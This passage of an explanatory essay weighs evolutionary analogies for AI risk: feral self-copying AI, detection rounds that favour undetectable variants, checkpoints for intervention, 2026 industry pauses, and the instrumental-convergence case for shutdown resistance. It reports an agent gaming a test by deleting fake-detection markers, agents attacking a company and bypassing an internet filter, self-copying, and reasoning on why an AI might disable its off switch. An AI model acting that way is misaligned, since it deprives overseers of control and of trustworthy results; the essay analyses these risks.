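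Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money would go feral, like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Over many generations, they could evolve to resist anyone who tried to switch them off, which Boudry and Friederich call a grave danger.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

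In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, success depends on what happens to survive and spread in an open environment, and human control erodes. This is close to the distinction between domestic and feral AI.

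Their evidence for the ecosystem scenario includes Tierra, a virtual world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and he let the copies compete for memory and processing time. The system made random copying errors, and when the memory filled up it deleted programs, starting with old or faulty ones. Before long, parasites of only 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead, which let them reproduce faster. Other programs then evolved resistance, and some evolved ways to exploit the parasites.

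*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* explains that researchers regard such experiments as real evolution acting on an artificial material. Nobody designed the parasites, and a program of 45 instructions cannot want anything, so selection can produce cheats without intelligence or malice. But Tierra's programs never became generally capable. Some of the most successful got shorter, because short programs copy themselves faster.

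The second example is much closer to current AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. It evolves them in these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive.
2. The agent uses the language model to rewrite its own code.
3. The system tests the new version on standard programming problems.
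4. If the new version works, it joins the archive and can have offspring of its own.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of one set of problems, up from 20 per cent. Only the code around the language model changed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such systems are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people chose the programming problems and so decided which agents would survive. That is true, but the agents did their own rewriting. Control over reproduction and control over selection can come apart, as *Real-World Robot Evolution* shows by classifying evolving robots according to whether people assist with each. The same classification works for other cases:

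| | People select | People do not select |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the copying** | Dog breeds, successive models from an AI company | Weeds whose seeds farmers sow by mistake |
| **Copying runs by itself** | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |

People set the goal for the Darwin Gödel Machine but do not control each copy. Setting the goal does not always produce the intended behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for not faking the results of their own software tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect fakes.

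AI can also inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent built at work, but a copy of an AI model inherits everything the original learned in training. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that evolving AI could improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations, and describes the potential speed as alarming. Boudry and Friederich draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same feature, because evolution directed by an intelligent designer is not blind. If the designer is an AI, though, humans may have no more control over the result than they would over blind selection.

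The PNAS paper objects to the comparison with domestic animals mainly because breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Farmers bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal outwit a farmer. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Domestic sheep and pigs have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives, so farmers have never had to control an animal that they were making steadily more intelligent.

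Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades. These programs now easily beat the best human players, but they are no harder to control than before. The example shows that ability in one task does not always bring a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it could not escape even if it had such a drive. An AI agent that writes software, uses the internet and spends money has many more options, and the livestock objection is still a good one for such agents.

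A self-copying system could be dangerous without being very intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates mammals. Szathmáry's institute goes further, claiming that any efficient self-copying system will eventually divert resources that humans need to survive. That doesn't follow without more information, because one competitor excludes another only when their needs overlap enough or the stronger one becomes numerous enough.

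### When control is imperfect

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control will favour whatever can get around it. Hand weeding illustrates this. Farmers in Asia have pulled barnyard grass from their rice fields for centuries. They tended to miss the plants that looked most like rice, and some barnyard grass now resembles young rice so closely that it is hard to tell the two apart.

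The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose there are 10,000 variants of a self-copying AI and investigators can detect all but one. In each round they find and remove 90 per cent of the detectable variants.

| After round | Detectable variants | Undetectable variants | Share undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,999 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
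| 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The investigators have removed 9,998 of the 10,000 variants, which is a great success by most standards. But they cannot detect one of the two that remain, and it will probably be the only one left after their next round.

This calculation assumes that nothing replaces the variants that the investigators remove. If the survivors copy themselves back up to 10,000 after each round, the percentages are the same as without replacement, but about 5,000 variants are undetectable after the fourth round. If people instead add about 9,000 new, detectable variants after each round, the undetectable variant remains about one in 10,000.

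Another assumption is that the trait is heritable, so that copies of an undetectable variant are also undetectable. If its copies are as easy to find as any others, undetectable variants stay at a few in 10,000 even when the population regrows. Being undetectable may also slow a variant's growth. A variant that avoids notice by using little computing power might only triple its numbers between rounds while the others multiply tenfold. It would then have 81 copies after four rounds, less than 1 per cent of the total.

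Finally, the investigators use the same method every time. HIV treatment shows the value of combining methods. The virus mutates so fast that it usually evolves resistance to a single drug, so doctors have prescribed three at once since the mid-1990s. If one virus in 10,000 could resist each drug, and resistance to one did not help with another, only one in a trillion could resist all three. Several imperfect controls can therefore work together where each would fail alone, which weakens the paper's claim that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute. Combining controls would fail, however, if the same trait defeated all of them, as might happen if an AI could tell when people were testing it.

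### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent PNAS a commentary that condensed his essay. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thought the three authors had overstated how near it was. They answered in July, and he responded with another essay.

They had already objected that Boudry assumed central control. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model that its developer has released for download, so thousands of users, hobbyists and criminals influence which versions spread. Boudry replied that this is still selective breeding. He argued that medieval farmers bred their crops without a central plan, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that every lineage will develop the same bad trait. He accepted that some people would select AI systems for being addictive or good at crime, but blamed those people's intentions, as with tobacco companies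 and cigarettes. This fairly identifies who would be responsible, but it would do little to reassure the people harmed.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The reply goes further and says that society must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might deserve special treatment. He also supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, so the two sides differ less in practice than in principle.

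The reply's next point is that as AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures easy to miss. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked like this for thousands of years without understanding genes. But a dog with a hidden flaw can hurt only the people near it, whereas an AI model can run in millions of places. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean about 300 failures a day if the model were used a million times daily.

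They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks current models only imitate the deceptive people in their training data. A moth with false eyes on its wings has something at stake, because its genes spread if the trick works, but he says that nothing about a language model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to square with his earlier essay, where he argued that developers retrain deceptive models and select against deception in later releases. If they do, deception that developers notice is a disadvantage, and deception that they miss is not. (Whether an AI could have goals without having evolved them is a separate question.)

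The most direct evidence about timing comes from tests in which researchers have reported AI systems copying themselves, sometimes without being explicitly told to. Müller and colleagues say this ability did not evolve but makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's second essay does not discuss these reports.

The last disagreement is about the PNAS paper's question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. The authors replied that they meant people knew how such diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen every route. The comparison makes a reasonable case for acting early, but it is not evidence of how close feral AI is.

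### How near is the ecosystem scenario?

Nobody in this debate disputes that selection can work on software, or that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous. The participants disagree about when such selection could begin and how bad it would be. Hendrycks thinks market competition already pushes AI in this direction. Müller and colleagues think AI may be close to escaping control. Boudry thinks current methods are not bringing AI close to that point, but finds it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them.

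Even then Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. This is less comforting than it sounds because, as he and Friederich point out, most computer viruses do not evolve. He also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But the chytrid fungus has probably wiped out several species of frog, because it can live on other hosts.

An AI that copied itself would need somewhere to run. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and need expensive chips, so unauthorised copies would be easier to notice than a computer virus that fits in a small file. Smaller models can run on a laptop but are less capable. The copies would also have to vary for natural selection to act on them. Identical copies could do a lot of damage, but they could not evolve until some of them changed and passed those changes on to further copies.

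Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to measure how close a system is. Regulators would check for five properties:

1. It can create new copies or instances of itself.
2. Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist.
3. It has some way of producing variants, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
4. Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success in avoiding detection.
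5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four properties, but its creators ran it isolated from the outside world. By this test, that isolation matters more than its capability.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They would bar an AI from renting computers on its own or deploying itself without supervision, and they would require developers to test in advance that they can shut it down. The rules are sensible, but the article doesn't give numbers for its thresholds.

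Epidemiologists measure how a disease spreads by the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for AI could be the average number of further copies each unauthorised copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If that number were 1.5, a hundred copies would become about 5,800 after ten generations, whereas at 0.8 about 11 would be left. People would need to catch only enough copies to keep the number below one, though evolution could push it up again if they were slow.

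### Could humans and AI evolve together?

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest a different outcome, in which humans and AI become one evolutionary unit. Such mergers have happened before. More than a billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and the pair became the ancestor of all animals, plants and fungi. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith called such changes major transitions in evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls a similar merger between humans and AI speculative.

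Natural selection could act on human–AI pairs only if they reproduced as pairs. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how that could happen. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If parents also copied the software from their own AI devices to their children's, families would pass on particular combinations of human and AI. Combinations that led to more surviving children would then become more common.

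In his 2026 paper, Rainey describes three routes. AI could remain a shared system that does not reproduce but affects which humans do well. It could form independent lineages that enter partnerships with humans. Or it could become part of how each child develops, as in the example of inherited devices. Only the last two could produce a new evolutionary unit. As a warning, Rainey cites cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that began as part of an animal's own body and now spread from animal to animal as separate, parasitic lineages.

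If humans merged with AI, they would not go extinct, but they might lose their independence. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from a microbe that moved into another cell. Human mitochondria keep only 37 of their ancestor's genes and cannot live on their own. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a similar concern, that the pressures shaping human–AI pairs could become hard to understand in terms of human values.

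Selection on inherited pairs would also be slow. A family would need more than a century to pass a pair down five times. AI companies replace their models every year or so, so the AI a child inherited would probably be obsolete before the child grew up.

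## Can humans respond in time where polar bears cannot?

Genes change too slowly to help humans keep up with AI or polar bears adapt to the loss of ice, because inherited traits have to spread from parents to offspring. But humans may see the danger coming, and they can also learn, pass laws and redesign machines within a single lifetime, so they may be able to respond faster than the bears.

### When evolution rescues a species

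Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population adapts to new conditions and starts to grow again. In 1995 Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt proposed comparing how long natural selection takes to adapt the population with how long the population takes to fall so low that chance events could wipe it out. If it falls that low before it has adapted, extinction is likely.

Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, worked out the odds when rescue depends on a new mutation:

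P ≈ 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r]

P is the probability that the population survives, N₀ is its size when the environment changes, and r is the fraction by which it then shrinks each generation. Each newborn has a chance u of carrying a helpful mutation, which improves reproduction by an amount s.

Suppose a population of 10,000 animals is shrinking by 1 per cent a generation, and one newborn in a million has a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 per cent.

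1. Roughly a million animals are born on the way down (10,000 ÷ 0.01).
2. On average, one of them has the mutation.
3. Chance can eliminate even a useful mutation, so this one has only about a 4 per cent probability of spreading, which is 2 × (0.03 − 0.01).

The population therefore has about a 4 per cent chance of survival. If it shrinks twice as fast, by 2 per cent a generation, half as many animals are born and the mutation is half as likely to spread, so the chance falls by three-quarters, to 1 per cent.

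A population is more likely to survive if some of its members already carry a variant that used to make no difference but now helps. In this example, such variants alone give the population about a 10.5 per cent chance of survival in the slow decline and 9.3 per cent in the fast one. Orr and Unckless caution that their results apply most directly to microbes, which can sometimes adapt by changing a single gene. Polar bears would probably need changes in many genes to raise cubs without hunting seals from the ice.

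### Three or four generations of bears

A polar bear generation lasts 11.5 years, so forty years is three or four generations. Regehr, Laidre and colleagues (2016), in *Conservation status of polar bears (Ursus maritimus)*, projected bear numbers over three generations under different assumptions about how closely numbers follow the sea ice. The most likely decline was 30, 43 or 4 per cent, depending on the assumption. Across their scenarios, the median probability of losing more than 30 per cent of the bears was 71 per cent, and that of losing more than half was 7 per cent.

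The forty-year figure is therefore the time to a probable large decline, not to extinction. If the population fell by 30 per cent every three generations, it would take about 27 generations, or a little over 300 years, to drop from 26,000 bears to 1,000. The decline could speed up, though, once the summer fasts last longer than the mothers' fat reserves can sustain them.

Even 27 generations is very few compared with the time polar bears took to adapt to the Arctic. The genetic study *Analyses of key genes involved in Arctic adaptation in polar bears* estimates that they evolved from brown bears and acquired their white fur, fat-rich diet and other Arctic adaptations in perhaps as few as 20,000 generations. Rescue would require less change, only enough for births to match deaths again, and some useful variation may already exist. *Habitat Selection and Intrapopulation Spatial Segregation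 in an Arctic Top Predator* suggests that some bears in James Bay, at the southern limit of the range, are adapted to conditions there. But melting ice may force those bears north, where they would interbreed with others and could lose their distinctive traits.

*Sea ice reduction drives genetic differentiation among Barents Sea polar bears* reports that bears around Svalbard lost genetic diversity over roughly 20 years of shrinking ice. Warming is thus making adaptation urgent while removing the genetic variation it requires. *Diverging transposon activity among polar bear sub-populations inhabiting different climate zones* (Godden, Rix and Immler, 2025) compared bears from two parts of Greenland and found differences in the activity of transposons, pieces of DNA that can move around the genome. These differences could be part of a response to heat, but they are far from evidence that a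 population is recovering.

Bears also respond within their own lifetimes. *Rapid Environmental Change Drives Increased Land Use by an Arctic Marine Predator* describes how some now spend more time on land. A bear can make that change in a single summer, but it finds little to eat there.

### Counting responses instead of years

A fair comparison between polar bears and humans counts how many response cycles each can complete before the change is over. A response cycle is the time it takes to react to a threat and find out whether the reaction worked. Evolution takes one generation per cycle, so polar bears get three or four cycles in forty years. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would get twenty in the same period.

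Nobody knows whether we will have forty years to respond to AI. If the dangerous part of the change took four years, the legislature would get two attempts, fewer than the bears have. So we also need to know how much the threat changes during each cycle. A typical polar bear region lost 1.26 ice-covered days a year between 1979 and 2014, according to Regehr and colleagues, or about two weeks per bear generation.

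The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A system's horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and later estimates are also close to four months. At four months per doubling, horizons would double six times during two years of legislating, growing 64-fold. If AI could do one-hour tasks when a legislator introduced the bill, it could do tasks of eight working days by the time the law took effect.

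For three recent AI laws, the time from proposal to entry into force ranges from one year to more than three.

| Law | From proposal to entry into force | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 12 months, to January 2026 | 3 | 8-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months, to January 2027 | 5.5 | 45-fold |
| EU AI Act | 39 months, to August 2024 | 9.75 | 860-fold |

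The last row overstates the growth, because task lengths doubled about every seven months over the longer period since 2019, a rate that gives growth nearer 50-fold. However, the process in Europe continued after the act entered into force. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the law.

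A law can remain effective as the technology it regulates improves. A speed limit still works when cars get faster, and a rule that developers must report serious accidents would still apply to an AI system 64 times as capable. Laws that specify a particular test or safeguard are the most likely to go out of date.

### What task length leaves out

The factor of 64 is much less certain than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Because growth compounds, though, doubling times 10 per cent either side of four months would give factors of about 44 and 102 over two years. The horizons themselves were less certain than the doubling time, and a systematic error in the human times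 could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A task that is 64 times longer is also not 64 times as hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress may have looked faster than it was while horizons were growing quickly through the shorter range.

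Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much real work does not. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff asked AI systems to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

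The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Using internal company data, he finds that AI reaches an 80 per cent success rate only on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's measure are more than 30 times higher. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who already knows a company's software works much faster than the generally skilled programmers in METR's comparison. Naam also argues that the real-world figure is growing more slowly than the forecasts assumed, which matters more here than its level.

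OpenAI's data gives some support to both sides. *Research acceleration* (2026), an update OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a modest 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. Even one doubling every seven months would produce an eleven-fold rise in two years. That is far below 64-fold, but still a large change in the time a parliament might take to debate a bill.

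The wider economy is changing more slowly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double.

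How much time humans have therefore depends on which danger they face. If people lose their influence gradually, as companies and governments replace them with AI, the pace of adoption matters most, and legislators may get several attempts to respond. If the danger comes from what the most capable system could do inside a laboratory, even one attempt that takes two years may come too late.

### The checkpoints argument

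Unlike polar bears, humans would be building the thing that threatens them, and they can decide not to. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who is sceptical of AI doom, wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one". The Noema essay takes a similar view. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints for intervention argument and set it out roughly as follows:

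1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
2. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity by making the right decisions along the way.

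Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. (He later came to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through deliberate misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this. It could keep copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. That is plausible for a superintelligence, but people might have a real chance of stopping a system that was only somewhat more capable than they are.

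They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising. But it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and enough of them agree to stop. New abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, and methods for looking inside a model can produce convincing but wrong explanations. The critics also point out elsewhere in their paper that scattered researchers could each take a harmless step and create a serious risk only when somebody combined the results, in which case nobody would have faced an obvious checkpoint.

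Combining checkpoints, like combining HIV drugs, helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Five independent checkpoints that each caught a dangerous system 70 per cent of the time would together miss about one such system in 400. But if people failed to recognise the danger, they would have no reason to stop at any of the five.

Independent tests can help people recognize the risk, but they take time. METR cautions on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay its measurements of new models or lead it to skip some releases.

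Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set itself an unusually clear checkpoint, the point at which its AI speeds up research so much that the company makes two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all the AI activity in its own development work. In August it reported that it did not believe it had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data, and Luisa Rodriguez describes its findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) As of October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

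That range extends to both sides of the line, so a company could not be sure whether it had reached its checkpoint, even if it had defined the checkpoint in advance and let outsiders in. The public cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Rodriguez points out that faster progress, whatever its cause, leaves less time to check one model before it helps build the next.

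### Two atmospheric problems

Humans have foreseen planetary harm before, with very different results.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to limit CFCs, and tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

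The ozone treaty shows that people can act together on a harm that most of them will never see. They acted before they fully understood the harm, and corrected the treaty as they learned more. But the treaty came 13 years after the warning and 28 months after the report of the hole. At METR's recent rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 128-fold in 28 months. People also had decades to recover from their slow start on ozone, because the damage was gradual and reversible.

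People have known about the danger of climate change for at least as long and have done much less about it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in that year. Some countries have cut their emissions substantially, and subsidies helped to make solar power cheap, but foresight alone did not stop global emissions from rising.

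CFCs were easier to phase out than fossil fuels. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and billions of people used them. Scientists can also detect CFCs in the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

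Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, as was the case with CFCs. But AI is closer to fossil fuels in value. A company or country that stops building it could give up a great deal of money and power, and nobody has a harmless substitute that does the same work. Large data centres are hard to hide, but no test can reveal a secret training run the way air samples can reveal CFC emissions. An agreement to limit AI would therefore need fewer participants than a climate agreement, but each would have strong reasons to break it.

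### Pauses and promises in 2026

Swoboda and colleagues supported their doubts about cooperation by citing the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. No leading company joined it. But companies did pause some of their work in 2026, so the record is now less one-sided.

In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, covering other training, evaluation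 and use with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Companies can evidently respond much faster than legislatures. At METR's rate, task lengths grow by only about 3 per cent in five days. Pausing also meant that OpenAI gave up a planned release. But each company was reacting to its own accidents and decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. This works for failures that people notice and survive, but it provides little evidence about a danger that a company has not noticed, or one where people would not survive the first accident.

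The industry did not pause together, either. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, only days after OpenAI's pause began. Within OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62 per cent from September, so the pause did not reduce overall use of AI there. OpenAI did put more people to work on safety, and the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September.

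Competition also weakened an earlier promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither committed his company to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Amodei's proposal addresses the problem that critics of the checkpoints argument identified, but it is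 harder to agree on how long to wait and who should wait first than on the principle.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Auditors could help people recognise danger earlier, and it matters that direct competitors signed the same text. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

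Four days before the accord, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either may build.

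An agreement that sets no limits can lead to one that does. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research the ozone layer and exchange information about it, but did not limit CFCs. They agreed on limits two and a half years later. The 1992 climate convention also set no binding limits on emissions, and global emissions were still rising more than thirty years later.

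## What changes if the AI pursues goals?

Treaties, safety tests and off switches are all barriers, and a barrier is less reliable against something that can look for a way around it. CFCs could not try to evade the limits governments placed on them, although someone in eastern China evidently kept making one of them. Polar bears are an awkward guide to this problem because their case combines a process that has no goals with people who do.

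### Three kinds of threat

Harm can come from a process with no goal, an agent indifferent to those it harms, or an agent that treats them as an obstacle.

| Threat | Example | Response to a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Process with no goal | A warming climate melts the sea ice | None |
| Indifferent agent | A developer drains a wetland to build houses, and the frogs die | Looks for another way to get the houses built |
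| Agent facing an obstacle | A farmer shoots the wolves that eat his sheep | Tries to defeat whatever protects the wolves |

People burn fuel to keep warm and get to work, not to harm bears, and the greenhouse gases they emit have no aims at all. If wildlife officers fed hungry bears in summer, the ice would not melt faster in response. But if a government closed a coal mine to save the ice, the mine's customers would probably buy their coal elsewhere.

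Indifference can also turn into conflict, a danger that the comparison with polar bears understates. The developer has no reason to think about frogs until conservationists get a court order to stop his pumps, and then he has a reason to fight the conservationists. Polar bears cannot understand what is happening to the ice, so they don't try to stop the people causing it. Humans who noticed that an AI was ruining the conditions they live in would try to stop it, which would give even an indifferent AI a reason to stop them.

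The comparison with extinctions also leaves out some ways of avoiding the danger. If a developer's project threatens frogs, a court can fine him, a charity can buy the land, or he may care about the frogs himself, but none of these can stop a change in the climate. People can similarly give an AI instructions, offer it something it needs, or train it to care about them before it has much power, whereas polar bears had no such influence over the people who burn coal.

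### The coffee argument

An AI could treat humans as an obstacle without disliking them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, unless its makers took special precautions. Bostrom developed the idea and called it instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow illustrates it with a superintelligence called Sia, whose goal might be to calculate the digits of pi or to put the Nike symbol on the moon. Bostrom thinks we could predict some of what Sia would do without knowing its final goal.

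The argument has these steps:

1. An AI has a final goal and makes plans to achieve it.
2. For most goals, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, gets more resources and becomes more capable.
3. A good planner will discover this and act on it, unless its goal or design gives it a stronger reason not to.
4. Humans can switch the AI off or change its goal, and they hold resources it could use.
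5. So capable AIs with very different goals would have a reason to resist humans and take their resources.

Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. As he puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," so the robot has a reason to stay switched on even though it does not fear death.

Two agents can also conflict without having opposite goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people will still compete for energy if there isn't enough for both projects.

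An AI has a stronger reason to resist being switched off the longer its goal takes to achieve. Suppose that in any hour there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody switches it off. If its task takes an hour, disabling the switch would hardly improve its chances of finishing. If it has to run continuously for a year, there is a 58 per cent chance that somebody will interrupt it, so disabling the switch could more than double its chances. The argument is therefore much weaker for an AI that answers one question at a time than for one that works on a project for months.

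### Do such goals come from evolution?

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, Boudry objects that the argument confuses two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals come from natural selection, which favours animals that live long enough to breed, so the urge to survive underlies everything an animal does. A program's goal is only a target for its current task, and no chess engine has ever resisted being unplugged a move before checkmate.

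Chess engines are a weak test here too, because they have no information about what could switch them off. They could not take the third step even if their goals were as persistent as an animal's. An AI agent that reads email, however, might well come across someone's plan to switch it off.

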